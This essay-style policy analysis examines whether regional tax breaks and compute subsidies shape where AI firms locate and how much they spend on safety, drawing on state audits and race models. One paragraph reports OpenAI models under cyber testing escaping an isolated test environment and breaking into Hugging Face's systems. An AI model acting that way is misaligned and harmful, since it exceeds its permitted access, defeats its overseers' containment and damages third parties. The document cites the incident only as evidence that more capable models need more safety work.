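There is little evidence that AI developers choose a region because its approval reassures customers, though the idea is plausible. A developer can hire an outside auditor without moving, so a region's approval will attract it only if customers value that approval more than the auditor's. Competition for talent probably protects site safety better than model safety, because clean air and safe streets make a region a better place for AI researchers to live, while a rule on model testing protects people elsewhere just as much.

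The case for letting regions experiment is better established in other fields. In 1967, California introduced vehicle emissions standards that became the basis for later federal ones. In *Environmental Federalism*, Oates doubts that the US would have adopted its successful 1990 national trading programme for sulphur emissions without earlier state and local schemes, which had shown that trading could work and exposed problems in its design.

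Oates's 2001 review also found little sign of a race to the bottom in US pollution control. Cities and states had reduced some kinds of air pollution well before the federal government set national standards in 1970. When the Reagan administration returned responsibility to the states in the 1980s, the economists List and Gerking found that environmental quality mostly held steady or improved. Fredriksson and Millimet, who studied 1977 to 1994, found that states spent more on pollution control when their neighbours had strict rules, but that lax neighbours had no effect. This evidence is encouraging, but it may apply less to AI safety, because the people who voted for cleaner air in Pittsburgh or New York benefited from it directly.

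Regional experiments with AI rules could show how much testing costs, how long it delays a product, and whether inspectors find anything useful. They would reveal much less about rare disasters. Suppose lax oversight creates a 1% chance of a disaster each year. There is about a 90% chance that nothing will happen in ten years, in which case the lax region will look as safe as a strict one, with lower costs. If a disaster happens, most of the victims may live in regions that never agreed to the experiment.

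### Why a building grant may not change testing

A tax break can change where a data centre is built without changing how models are tested. A developer usually decides at headquarters how to test a model, and that decision covers all the model's users. Where to put a data centre is a separate decision, and in Abilene a company other than the developer owns the chips. This argument doesn't depend on whether regions choose good rules.

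Suppose a developer could buy another $1 million of testing, which would save it $0.8 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. A developer that cares only about profit won't buy it, because it would lose $0.2 million. Now a region gives the developer $100 million for a building. The developer ends up with $100 million if it skips the testing and $99.8 million if it buys it, so it still won't buy the testing. If the testing would have saved $1.2 million, the developer would have bought it with or without the grant.

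Economists call this kind of support a lump sum, because the amount doesn't depend on what the firm does next. A developer that spends x on testing and saves S(x) as a result earns S(x) − x + G, where G is the grant. It keeps spending on tests until the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar. The grant doesn't change where that point is, so a lump sum makes the developer neither more careful nor more reckless.

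Per-unit support is different because it lowers the price of each additional purchase. If the $1 million of testing consists entirely of compute and a voucher pays 30% of the bill, the developer pays $0.7 million to save $0.8 million, so the testing is worth buying. If only half the cost is compute and the rest is staff, the developer pays $0.85 million and still turns it down.

Many real subsidies are not pure lump sums. The sales tax exemption at Meta's Louisiana site saves the company more with every chip it buys. Without the exemption, $1 of chips would cost almost $1.10, so the exemption cuts the price by about 9%. Even if the full cost of a $1 million test were for chips, the exemption would lower that cost only to about $0.91 million, still more than the $0.8 million the test saves. The exemption would change the decision only for tests that were already almost worth buying.

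A cap can turn per-unit support into a lump sum. New Jersey's tax credit grows with a company's investment up to $250 million. Once a company reaches that limit, the credit no longer lowers the cost of buying more servers.

This argument defends tax breaks better than it defends oversight relief, because it is about money, not rules. The $1 million of testing in the example costs the developer more than it saves, so the developer buys it only if a rule requires it. If the region with the developer's headquarters drops that rule, the testing stops, however much other regions pay for buildings.

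### Start-ups and cheaper compute

The reasoning about lump sums assumes that a developer can pay for every test worth buying. A start-up that is short of cash may not be able to. Suppose it has $1 million and can't borrow more. A test costing $1 million would save it $1.5 million, but spending the money on engineers would bring in $3 million, so it hires the engineers. A $1 million grant would let it do both. But if it could also turn $1 million into $2 million through marketing, it would spend the grant on that and put off the test.

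A grant can also give a start-up more to lose. If a start-up with $5 million causes an accident that does $50 million of harm, it goes bankrupt and loses only $5 million. A test that cuts the chance of the accident by ten percentage points is then worth $0.5 million to it. If a grant raises its assets to $15 million, the same test is worth $1.5 million. The grant has this effect only if the company still has the money when the victims sue, so coupons already spent on compute wouldn't help.

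These exceptions probably matter more in Shanghai, which gives coupons to small firms, than in US states that spend most of their money on data centres. Many of the firms that benefit rent someone else's model, so they may test their own products more without changing how the developer tested the model.

Large developers are an exception too when a subsidy makes compute cheaper, although the same discount applies to training a bigger model.

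## Do subsidies decide where AI firms go?

Subsidies probably determine where a minority of data centres are built, but there is little sign that they determine where developers do their research. This matters for safety because a firm's threat to leave is more credible if modest cost differences lead firms to move. The most detailed research covers factories and other large employers, so it is only indirect evidence about AI firms. State auditors have studied where companies build data centres, but not what developers spend on safety.

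### Bidding for large employers

Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, fitted the auction model described earlier to about 400 US subsidy deals from 2002 to 2017. The average firm promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Bidding for Firms*, which is Slattery's own summary of the study. The firm draws up a shortlist of suitable sites before it asks for offers, and the winning state has to pay just enough to beat the runner-up:

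winning subsidy = (profit in runner-up state − profit in winning state) + runner-up's offer

Suppose a firm would earn $500 million in state A and $530 million in state B. Hosting it is worth $170 million to A and $100 million to B. B will bid up to $100 million, which would give the firm a total of $630 million there. A must therefore pay $130 million, of which $30 million makes up for the lower profit and $100 million matches B's offer.

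If neither state could offer a subsidy, the firm would choose B and earn $530 million, and B would get its $100 million benefit for free. Bidding raises the combined gain from $630 million to $670 million, because the firm goes to the state that values it more. But the firm gets $100 million more than without subsidies, and the two states together get $60 million less.

Slattery can't observe what a firm would have earned in each state, and so infers it from the winning bids. For example, two identical car plants might both have South Carolina as the runner-up, with one going to Alabama for $100 million and the other to Ohio for $140 million. If Alabama and Ohio differ only in their labour laws, Alabama's must be worth $40 million more to the firm than Ohio's. By the same method, Slattery estimates that a state that raises its corporate tax rate by one percentage point must offer an average-sized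 manufacturer $11 million more in subsidies.

If no state had offered these subsidies, about half of the firms would have gone elsewhere, and firms' profits and states' benefits combined would have been about 4% lower. States paid more than $40 billion, but competition raised their benefits by only about $13 billion. Many states in the Midwest and South would have lost most of the firms they had attracted. California, New York, Texas and Virginia would have kept all of theirs or gained some, so subsidies seem to matter least in several states where the AI industry is already strong.

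The 4% gain from competition shrinks to 1.2% once Slattery subtracts what firms pay consultants to find sites and negotiate, and it disappears if states slightly overestimate what a firm is worth to them. The gain also includes only firms' profits and the value states place on hosting them, so if a subsidy led to a less safe AI model, the harm to people elsewhere would be left out.

### How often a subsidy tips the decision

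*'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (Bartik, 2018) reviews 34 estimates from 30 US studies of the "but for" share, the share of subsidized projects that would not have come without the subsidy. Bartik concludes that typical incentives change the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive them, so at least three quarters would have made a similar decision anyway. Bartik adds that many of the studies are biased toward finding too large an effect.

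Bartik's range estimates what firms would have done if only the place they chose had offered no incentive, while Slattery's "about half" estimates what would happen if every state stopped at once. In Slattery's model, a state that withdrew its subsidy alone would always lose the firm, because the winning bid is only just enough to beat the runner-up. In the example above, the firm would compare $500 million in A with $630 million in B. The two therefore differ even more on the effect of withdrawing a single incentive than their figures suggest.

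The studies probably disagree mainly because they examined different deals. Slattery's sample consists of large projects that states competed for. Most incentives go to ordinary firms, many of which may never have considered another state. *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives* (Slattery and Zidar, 2020) found that over 30% of new establishments with more than 1,000 employees receive an individually negotiated subsidy, compared with under 0.2% of those with fewer than 250.

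Slattery's model also assumes that the firm would have accepted the runner-up's offer. But a firm that has already chosen a state can still ask a second state for a bid in order to get more from the first. The model would count that subsidy as decisive even though the firm would have chosen the same state without it.

A subsidy for a large AI data centre resembles both kinds of deal. The data centre is as big as the projects Slattery studied, and its owner may well have a shortlist of sites. But the sales tax exemption it receives usually goes to any company that meets the conditions, including those that would have built there anyway.

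### What regions get for the money

States bid for firms mainly because they expect jobs. Slattery and Zidar compared the places that won 543 subsidy deals with the runners-up, and found that employment in the firm's industry rose by about 1,500 jobs in the winning place, close to what the average firm had promised. They did not find strong evidence that the deals increased growth in the wider local economy.

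Slattery and Zidar studied the Volkswagen plant in Tennessee. Volkswagen started with 400 metropolitan areas, narrowed them down to 12, and chose Chattanooga over Huntsville, Alabama, less than two hours' drive away. Tennessee offered $558 million, and Alabama offered at least $386 million. A Tennessee official predicted that the plant would help create 14,000 jobs. Employment in vehicle and other transport manufacturing in Chattanooga's county rose by about 2,750, but Slattery and Zidar could not detect an increase in total employment.

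Such overestimates could affect safety as well as budgets, because an official who believes a firm is worth five times its true value will be willing to spend more money and accept less oversight to attract it.

### Are data centres more mobile than factories?

A typical 250,000-square-foot data centre has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. A data centre's owner therefore depends much less on a large local workforce than a carmaker does. Data centres that serve the public tend to be near customers, but JLARC thinks remote areas may be able to compete for some AI work, such as training models.

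Power and land limit this mobility. According to Georgia DOAA's 2025 evaluation, companies usually rule out places prone to hurricanes, floods or earthquakes first, and then look for roads, water, fibre-optic cables and above all cheap and reliable electricity. They typically consider subsidies only once they have a shortlist. A tax break won't bring a data centre to a county with no spare power, but it could determine which of two counties with spare power gets one. People in the industry told the Georgia researchers that the lack of an incentive can "kill the deal", even though offering one may not secure it.

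In 2009, North Carolina was the early favourite for an Apple data centre. When Apple indicated that it preferred Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple chose North Carolina. Virginia broadened its own tax exemption the next year, partly to compete with its neighbour. Nobody outside Apple can know whether its interest in Virginia was genuine or a way to get a better offer.

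Between 2012 and 2016, a third of states made it easier for data centres to qualify for tax breaks. In 2022 Georgia reduced the number of jobs a data centre must create to qualify in its smallest counties from 20 to five. This is direct evidence that states compete for data centres by relaxing the conditions on tax breaks, but it doesn't show that they relax safety rules.

### What state auditors found

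State evaluations have produced very different "but for" shares for data centre exemptions.

| Evaluation | Method | Share due to the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2019 | Size of the tax saving relative to operating costs | Up to 90% |
| Georgia, 2022 | Borrowed from Virginia | 90% |
| Georgia, 2025 | Regression on national data | 30% |
| Minnesota, 2025 | Regression on national data | 50% in 2013, 24% in 2024 |

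Virginia's figure comes from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019). The auditors estimated that the exemption was worth 21% of data centres' operating costs over 20 years. They then applied a scale developed by Bartik that converts the size of an incentive into the share of activity it is likely to cause. They predicted the figure from costs and did not count companies that came or stayed away. JLARC said the prediction leaves out other reasons for choosing a site, which is a large omission for northern Virginia, the world's biggest data centre market.

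JLARC also asked data centre representatives, who ranked incentives among their top four factors in choosing a location. All of them said the exemption had decided their choice between sites that were otherwise similar in cost. They may be right, but they have an interest in keeping the exemption.

When researchers at the University of Georgia first evaluated their state's tax exemption for data centres, too few companies had used it for the state to release any data, so they adopted Virginia's estimate that 90% of the investment would not have come to the state without the exemption. By 2025 they had tax records on 34 data centres and a commercial database covering the whole country. They used a regression that controlled for fixed features of a place, such as its climate, and for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers, and estimated the share at 30%.

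Justice and Shepherd (2025), two of the same researchers, found in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* that Minnesota's exemption became less effective as nearby states introduced their own or loosened their conditions. Minnesota gave up $44 million in tax revenue in 2013, when half of data centre construction was due to the exemption, and $69 million in 2024, when only a quarter was. This is what one would expect if states were competing, with each giving up more revenue for less additional construction.

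The 30% estimate is more credible than the 90% one because it uses data on where companies built. But the researchers estimated data centre employment from floor space instead of counting workers, and a state may introduce an exemption just when it expects a boom, which would make the exemption look more effective than it is. The Georgia and Minnesota results also come from the same team, so they are not fully independent. Even so, both recent figures are close to the top of Bartik's range.

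Whether an exemption looks worthwhile depends heavily on the share of economic activity attributed to it. In 2022 Georgia DOAA reported that the state's exemption added about $10.50 to its economy for each dollar of lost tax. In 2025 the figure was $2.86. GPB (2026) reports that the state's auditors also had to correct their summary of the 2025 evaluation. They had credited data centres with 28,350 construction-related jobs without subtracting the 70% that would have existed anyway. The corrected number was 8,505.

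Georgia gave up about $474 million in state tax through its data centre exemption in the 2025 fiscal year. About $332 million of that went to data centres that would have come anyway, if those were of average size. The state had about 1,870 permanent data centre jobs, of which about 560 could be attributed to the exemption. Georgia therefore gave up roughly $840,000 for each of those jobs in a single year, although this figure leaves out construction work, which accounts for most of the economic benefit. In Slattery and Zidar's sample, the average subsidy was $120,000 per promised job, spread over ten years.

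### The Texas exemption

Texas introduced its sales tax exemption when data centres were much smaller. The exemption cost the state between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022 (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*). The cost passed $150 million in 2023 and will be at least $1.3 billion in 2026. The state comptroller expects the exemption to cost $3.2 billion over the next two years. Three years earlier, the same office had forecast about $180 million for the 2027–2028 budget.

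The timing suggests that the exemption did not cause the boom. It had existed for years while few large data centres used it, and its cost rose only when demand for AI did. But the exemption may still have affected how much of the boom went to Texas. The annual cost doesn't show whether it did, because it covers both the companies that the exemption attracted and those that would have come anyway.

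Texas has other attractions. Georgia DOAA lists it among the data centre hubs with the country's cheapest electricity, and operators in Virginia told JLARC that they need power and large areas of flat land. Good access to both can also save time, since a company that can connect to the grid at once starts earning sooner than one that has to wait for a new power line.

Suppose a company plans a $10 billion data centre that will earn $2 billion a year. A six-month delay would cost it $1 billion. If losing a tax exemption would add 7%, or $700 million, to the cost of the site, the company should pay the tax rather than accept the delay. Fast permits would then be one of the most valuable things a region can offer, and they cost its budget very little. A region that competes on speed has more reason to cut back inspections than one that competes on tax.

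This evidence casts doubt on claims like the company's statement in the Haskell County agreement that it would not build without a full property tax abatement. That may be true of Haskell, since a rural county might easily lose a project to the county next door. But if Georgia's 30% applied in Texas, most companies that said the same about the state's sales tax exemption would be wrong.

### The 2026 repeals

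If subsidies decide where data centres go, states that withdraw them should lose projects. Several states began withdrawing them in 2026, mainly because of the cost. Ohio's tax exemption cost nearly $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with a forecast of $136 million, according to Seattle DJC's *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers* (2026).

Ohio's governor responded by suspending approval of new exemptions. Stein (2026), in *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment*, notes that the order left existing ones in place and puts their value at about $2 billion in the previous year, including local tax. Lawmakers then failed to agree on how large the tax break should be, Tomich (2026) reports in *Tax dispute derails Ohio effort to regulate data centers*. A bill to end new exemptions had its first hearing in the state Senate in late November,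 but it is unlikely to pass, according to The Columbus Focal's *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026).

Pennsylvania went further when its House voted in June, with support from both parties, to revoke the exemption for data centre equipment. One supporter of the bill, whose county had proposals for 16 data centres, compared the situation to a "gold rush" (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry*, 2026). *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them* (Corbley, 2026) reports that the full legislature passed a repeal later that month. CBPP counts only Maine as having repealed its subsidies entirely, so Pennsylvania may have kept some other support.

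Other states made smaller changes, or tried to. Plautz and Tomich (2026), in *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts*, report that Washington ended its exemption for replacement equipment and that Minnesota expects to save $140 million over four years by taxing data centres' electricity. Attempts to cut the tax breaks stalled in Illinois and Arizona. The National Taxpayers Union, which defends such exemptions on much the same grounds as the Tax Foundation, says Virginia's legislature ended its regular session without a budget because of a dispute over the state's exemption.

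Repealing state tax exemptions could raise the cost of a data centre by 7% or more, according to *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). The Data Center Coalition warned, as it had in North Carolina, that companies might look elsewhere. Plautz and Tomich report the warning but name no project that moved.

This is weak evidence that companies will stay. Most of the changes were only months old by the end of 2026, and a company that has started building can't easily leave. Companies told JLARC that they consider costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a site, so the effect should appear first in projects not yet announced. Lost projects are hard to count, because a company that drops a state from its shortlist has no reason to say so. A better test would compare new projects in Ohio and Pennsylvania over the next few years with those in neighbouring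 states that kept their exemptions.

The repeals may also make future subsidies less effective. Amazon, Meta and Google could lose exemptions that were supposed to last for decades, according to Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks* (2026). A company that has seen one state cancel a 20-year tax break will value the next state's promise less, and may prefer cash, cheap land or a quick permit, which are harder for a later legislature to take back.

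If many states repeal their exemptions together, companies will have less reason to move, because the alternatives will cost more too. A proposal by Ohio senator Bernie Moreno would have this effect nationwide by imposing a federal tax equal to 100% of any tax incentive that a state or local government gives a data centre (Bramwell, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). The incentives would then be worth nothing to companies. This is close to the ban that Slattery modelled, although states could still compete by offering weaker rules.

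The 7% figure also helps show how much a safety rule might matter. It comes to $700 million on a $10 billion data centre. If a model-testing rule cost a developer $20 million, that would be 0.2% of the same budget. If few companies leave over $700 million, hardly any should leave over $20 million, unless the rule also delays construction or the release of a model.

### Research offices

Unlike a data centre, a research office uses little power and few machines, and most of its cost is staff. Nobody seems to have measured how much subsidies affect where AI developers put their researchers, but studies of other firms suggest that talent matters more than subsidies.

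Slattery found that a state where the share of people with a college degree is six percentage points higher can attract a high-tech manufacturer with a subsidy $36 million smaller. These manufacturers also prefer places where their industry is already concentrated. These preferences should be stronger for a research laboratory, which depends on specialists more than a factory does. When Amazon chose sites for its second headquarters, an office project, several cities offered larger subsidies than the winners did.

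The average subsidy is small compared with a large AI developer's payroll. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year, or $500 million a year in total. The average subsidy in Slattery's data, $150 million over ten years, would provide $15 million a year, or 3% of that payroll. If even one researcher in 20 refused to move, the developer might well lose more than it gained. A wage credit like Quebec's, which refunds 22% of qualifying pay, is large enough to change the result, at least for a new office that doesn't require anyone to move.

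A developer can also put its data centres in one state and its researchers in another. The state with the researchers can then regulate them with less fear that they will leave. The developer may still threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere if that state regulates its research. This threat is easy to make, since the developer may have planned to build elsewhere anyway to get cheaper power.

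## Does cheaper computing make developers spend more on safety?

A developer that pays less for compute can spend the savings on safety tests or on building more capable models sooner. Nobody seems to have measured how developers use the savings from a tax break, so the evidence is mostly theoretical. It suggests that the direction of the effect depends on how much harder AI is to keep safe as it becomes more capable, and that tax breaks of the usual size don't change much either way.

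### A race with a shared risk

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that compete to build a powerful AI system. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance helps it win the race, and safety makes it less likely to cause a disaster that hurts every developer. Two formulas describe what the compute produces:

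p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A developer uses X_p compute for performance and X_s for safety. The performance of its system is p, and s is the developer's odds of not causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance that it causes none. A measures how well the developer turns compute into safety, and B measures how well it turns compute into performance.

The exponent α describes how quickly safety improves with the compute spent on it, and β describes the same for performance. If α is 0.5, a developer that quadruples its safety compute doubles its odds of a safe outcome, as long as performance stays the same. θ, the safety-performance trade-off, is the degree to which making a system more capable makes it harder to keep safe. If θ is 1, a developer that doubles its performance halves its odds of a safe outcome unless it also does more safety work. If θ is 0, performance doesn't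 affect safety. θ could be negative if only safe systems perform well in the market, as in Jensen and colleagues' example of driverless cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one with a performance of 3 beats one with a performance of 1 three times out of four. The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

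σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

where q is its chance of winning, σ is the chance that no developer causes a disaster, and r is the price of compute. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster. Two developers that each have a 90% chance of avoiding one then have only an 81% chance of both avoiding it. In the other version only the winner can cause a disaster.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

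Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. When θ is below that threshold, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely.

The threshold comes from combining the two formulas. If a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c, its odds change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). The additional safety compute raises the odds by a factor of c^α, while the additional performance lowers them by a factor of c^(θβ).

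Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a developer starts with odds of 9 of avoiding a disaster, which is a 90% chance. It then quadruples both uses of compute. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 12.7 and the chance to about 93%. If θ is 1, neither changes. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to 6.4 and the chance to about 86%.

This example keeps the split between safety and performance fixed. Jensen and colleagues instead solve for a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can do better by changing its own choices while the others keep theirs, so developers can change the split when the price changes. Suppose there are two identical developers, either can cause a disaster, and a disaster costs each of them half the value of the prize. They start with odds of 9, and the price of compute then falls by three quarters. Solving the model's equations gives these results:

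| θ | Performance compute | Safety compute | Money spent on safety | Each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 times as much | 3.4 times as much | Falls 16% | Rises from 90% to 92% |
| 1 | 4 times as much | 4 times as much | Unchanged | Stays at 90% |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times as much | 4.4 times as much | Rises 9% | Falls from 90% to 89% |

The changes in risk are smaller than with a fixed split, because developers move compute toward safety when the danger grows and away from it when the danger shrinks. They use more compute for safety in all three cases. But when θ is 1.5 they spend more money on safety and end up less safe, and when θ is 0.5 they spend less and end up safer. A region that judged its subsidy's effect on safety only by developers' safety budgets could therefore be misled.

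### Many regions or one champion

When many regions offer similar tax breaks to any company that comes, rival developers all pay less for compute, so the result for identical developers applies. That result depends on θ. No region can choose θ, and a region that suspects θ is high can't do much alone, because the other regions will keep offering subsidies.

A region might instead subsidize a single developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster almost impossible. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it doesn't have to worry about the race and can spend its cheap compute on safety. Unless θ is low, however, a modest subsidy makes a disaster more likely, for much the same reason that a price cut for everyone does, and only a larger subsidy reverses this.

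Probably no region could afford the large version. Anthropic, a leading developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. New Jersey's maximum tax credit of $250 million would cover a little over two days of that spending.

Jensen and colleagues also ask which developer to subsidize, using examples in which the favoured developer pays half as much as its rival. If one developer is better at producing performance and θ is high, any subsidy is worse than none, although helping the stronger developer does less damage than helping the weaker one. At somewhat lower values of θ, subsidizing only the stronger developer is the best policy. At low values, when either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better because a wider gap would push the weaker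 developer to cut corners.

Regions often back the weaker developer, since a city with a promising start-up wants it to catch up with the leaders. In the model, this is the wrong choice if θ is high, because it narrows the gap between the competitors and so gives both of them more reason to neglect safety.

Favouring the more careful developer can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues define a careful developer as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the careful developer is better when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but subsidizing the rival may be safer when the careful developer is only slightly more careful. If either developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference in their beliefs doesn't guarantee that the careful one should get the subsidy.

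The same thing can happen when "careful" means that a developer expects to lose more from a disaster. If a region subsidizes the careful developer, its reckless rival sacrifices safety to keep up, and the careful developer's own safety work may not make up for that. If the region subsidizes the reckless developer instead, that developer is under less pressure to sacrifice safety, and the careful one won't sacrifice much to stay in the race. I would not expect an economic development office to choose correctly, since it would have to know how the developers compare in carefulness and skill, how large θ is, and whether the loser of the race can also cause a disaster.

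### What the race model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of their results mathematically. They solved the model for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every combination they tried. They describe these claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results. The threshold for identical developers has stronger support because the algebra above gives the same result.

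The prize is also fixed, so a better system makes a developer more likely to win but doesn't make winning more valuable. The result about very large subsidies depends on this assumption. A champion with no serious rivals might still put its cheap compute into performance, because customers would pay more for a better model.

The model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race. This limits its use for regional policy, because compute vouchers are often meant to help new firms start. A new entrant adds competition and may add another possible source of disaster, but the model can't show how large these effects are. It has only one input, so it doesn't cover wage credits like Quebec's, which make both safety researchers and other engineers cheaper to employ.

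### Customers who want safe products

Developers also sell their models to businesses that lose money when a model misbehaves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly.

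The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm can add safety training of its own before it competes for customers. Its cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / N^g

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for imperfect training, N is the effective amount of safety data, and g is how quickly accidents fall as N grows. The provider's data count toward N for every firm, but less than a firm's own data would, because they are less specific to its product.

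A safer model saves the firms money, so the provider can charge them more for it and has a reason to invest in safety even though it isn't liable for accidents. But the provider captures only part of the saving. Suppose an improvement would save ten firms $1 million each, and the provider could get 40% of that through higher fees. It would gain $4 million, so it won't make the improvement if the cost is $6 million, even though the firms would save $10 million. The firms would gain by paying for it together, but each one negotiates separately.

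Tsoy finds that firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because safer products win customers from rivals. But more competition doesn't always increase safety, since it also reduces the profits firms have to invest.

Minimum safety standards never reduce total safety investment in this model, and raise it when they are stricter than the market would produce. Tsoy contrasts this with an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak regulation can backfire. Very strict standards could still lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. Subsidies for safety training also raise investment, at the public's expense.

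A general tax break on compute would probably raise safety investment in Tsoy's model too. When AI systems cost less to run, firms sell more, so each reduction in the accident rate saves them more money. Safety training also becomes cheaper to the extent that it uses compute.

Cheaper compute can make AI less safe in Jensen and colleagues' model but not in Tsoy's, mainly because Tsoy's has nothing like θ, so making the AI more capable doesn't make it more dangerous. The provider also isn't racing a rival for a prize, and the harm falls on firms that can bargain with the provider over it. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that AI doesn't let any firm drive its competitors out of business. These assumptions are reasonable for toxic replies or bad advice about bookings, but much less so for an AI that helps someone attack a power grid, since most of the victims wouldn't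 be customers and the damage could exceed what the developer could pay.

### How strong is the trade-off in current models?

Most experiments measure a "safety tax", the capability a model loses when its developer trains it to be safe. For reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in performance on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety data and found that greater safety came with a greater loss of general ability. According to the survey, methods for reducing the tax are effective but still leave a slight loss.

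These experiments show how much capability a developer gives up for safety, whereas θ is how much harder safety becomes when capability rises. A few results bear more directly on θ. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which training on examples of step-by-step reasoning severely damaged a model's safety, as one would expect if θ were positive.

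*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) offers partly contrary evidence. It compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, which it attributes to their ability to reason about and check their own answers. But it also found that safety may deteriorate when developers train a finished model further or train one model to imitate another. The effect of added capability on safety may therefore depend a lot on how developers add it.

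None of this establishes whether θ is above or below α/β. To find out, researchers would also need to know how quickly safety improves with compute, and Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on this than on how quickly performance does. They mention one study, by Bai and colleagues, in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as models grew. Tests like these tend to measure whether a model resists harmful requests. A more capable model could refuse more of them and still be more dangerous, because it can do more damage when it fails.

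OpenAI's experience in 2026 is more direct evidence that stronger models need more safety work. In July, models it was testing for hacking skills escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. In August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers.

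This suggests that θ was positive for OpenAI but doesn't show how large it was. A tax break on chips would make the monitoring and the monitored training cheaper by the same proportion. It would not shorten the two-week pause, and it would make each idle day only slightly less expensive. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down, so developers with similar access to compute can make quite different choices about delay.

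### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and gives the company's own figures. Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety work from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

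This figure probably underestimates Anthropic's safety effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute used by classifiers that screen for harmful use. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model.

Other developers' figures would be hard to compare with this one. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a way to classify developers' uses of compute, but acknowledge that the boundaries are too fuzzy to identify exactly which activities will improve capabilities. They also want a definition that still works if companies relabel their work to get around it. A region that paid only for "safety compute" would face the same difficulty.

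*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a more ambitious commitment, OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. That percentage isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which covers only research and development in a single week.

Gan also models how a developer should divide compute between capability research, safety research and customers. The model isn't about subsidies, but it is relevant to them because capability research speeds up with a developer's total compute, while safety learning depends only on the share that goes to safety. If a developer doubled its compute and kept the same shares, its capability research would speed up by about 41%, but its safety learning wouldn't speed up. Dangerous models would then arrive when the developer knew less about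 controlling them. The developer would also pass through each dangerous stage more quickly, which reduces risk, but in Gan's main scenario the lost learning has a larger effect on risk.

This assumption is pessimistic. In Jensen and colleagues' model, by contrast, safety research can improve with total compute. Gan also takes the risk figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates. Still, Gan's model illustrates how a subsidy can increase safety compute without improving safety.

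### Are the tax breaks large enough to matter?

At Meta's Louisiana site, the sales tax exemption lets the company buy 9.56% more chips for the same money. Suppose chips were its only computing cost and it used the saving to expand safety and performance equally. With α and β at 0.5 and starting odds of 9, its chance of avoiding a disaster would fall from 90% to 89.8% if θ were 1.5, or rise to 90.2% if θ were 0.5. Shanghai's more generous vouchers give a 30% discount, which lets a firm rent 43% more compute. The chance would still change by less than one percentage point, to 89.2% or 90.8%.

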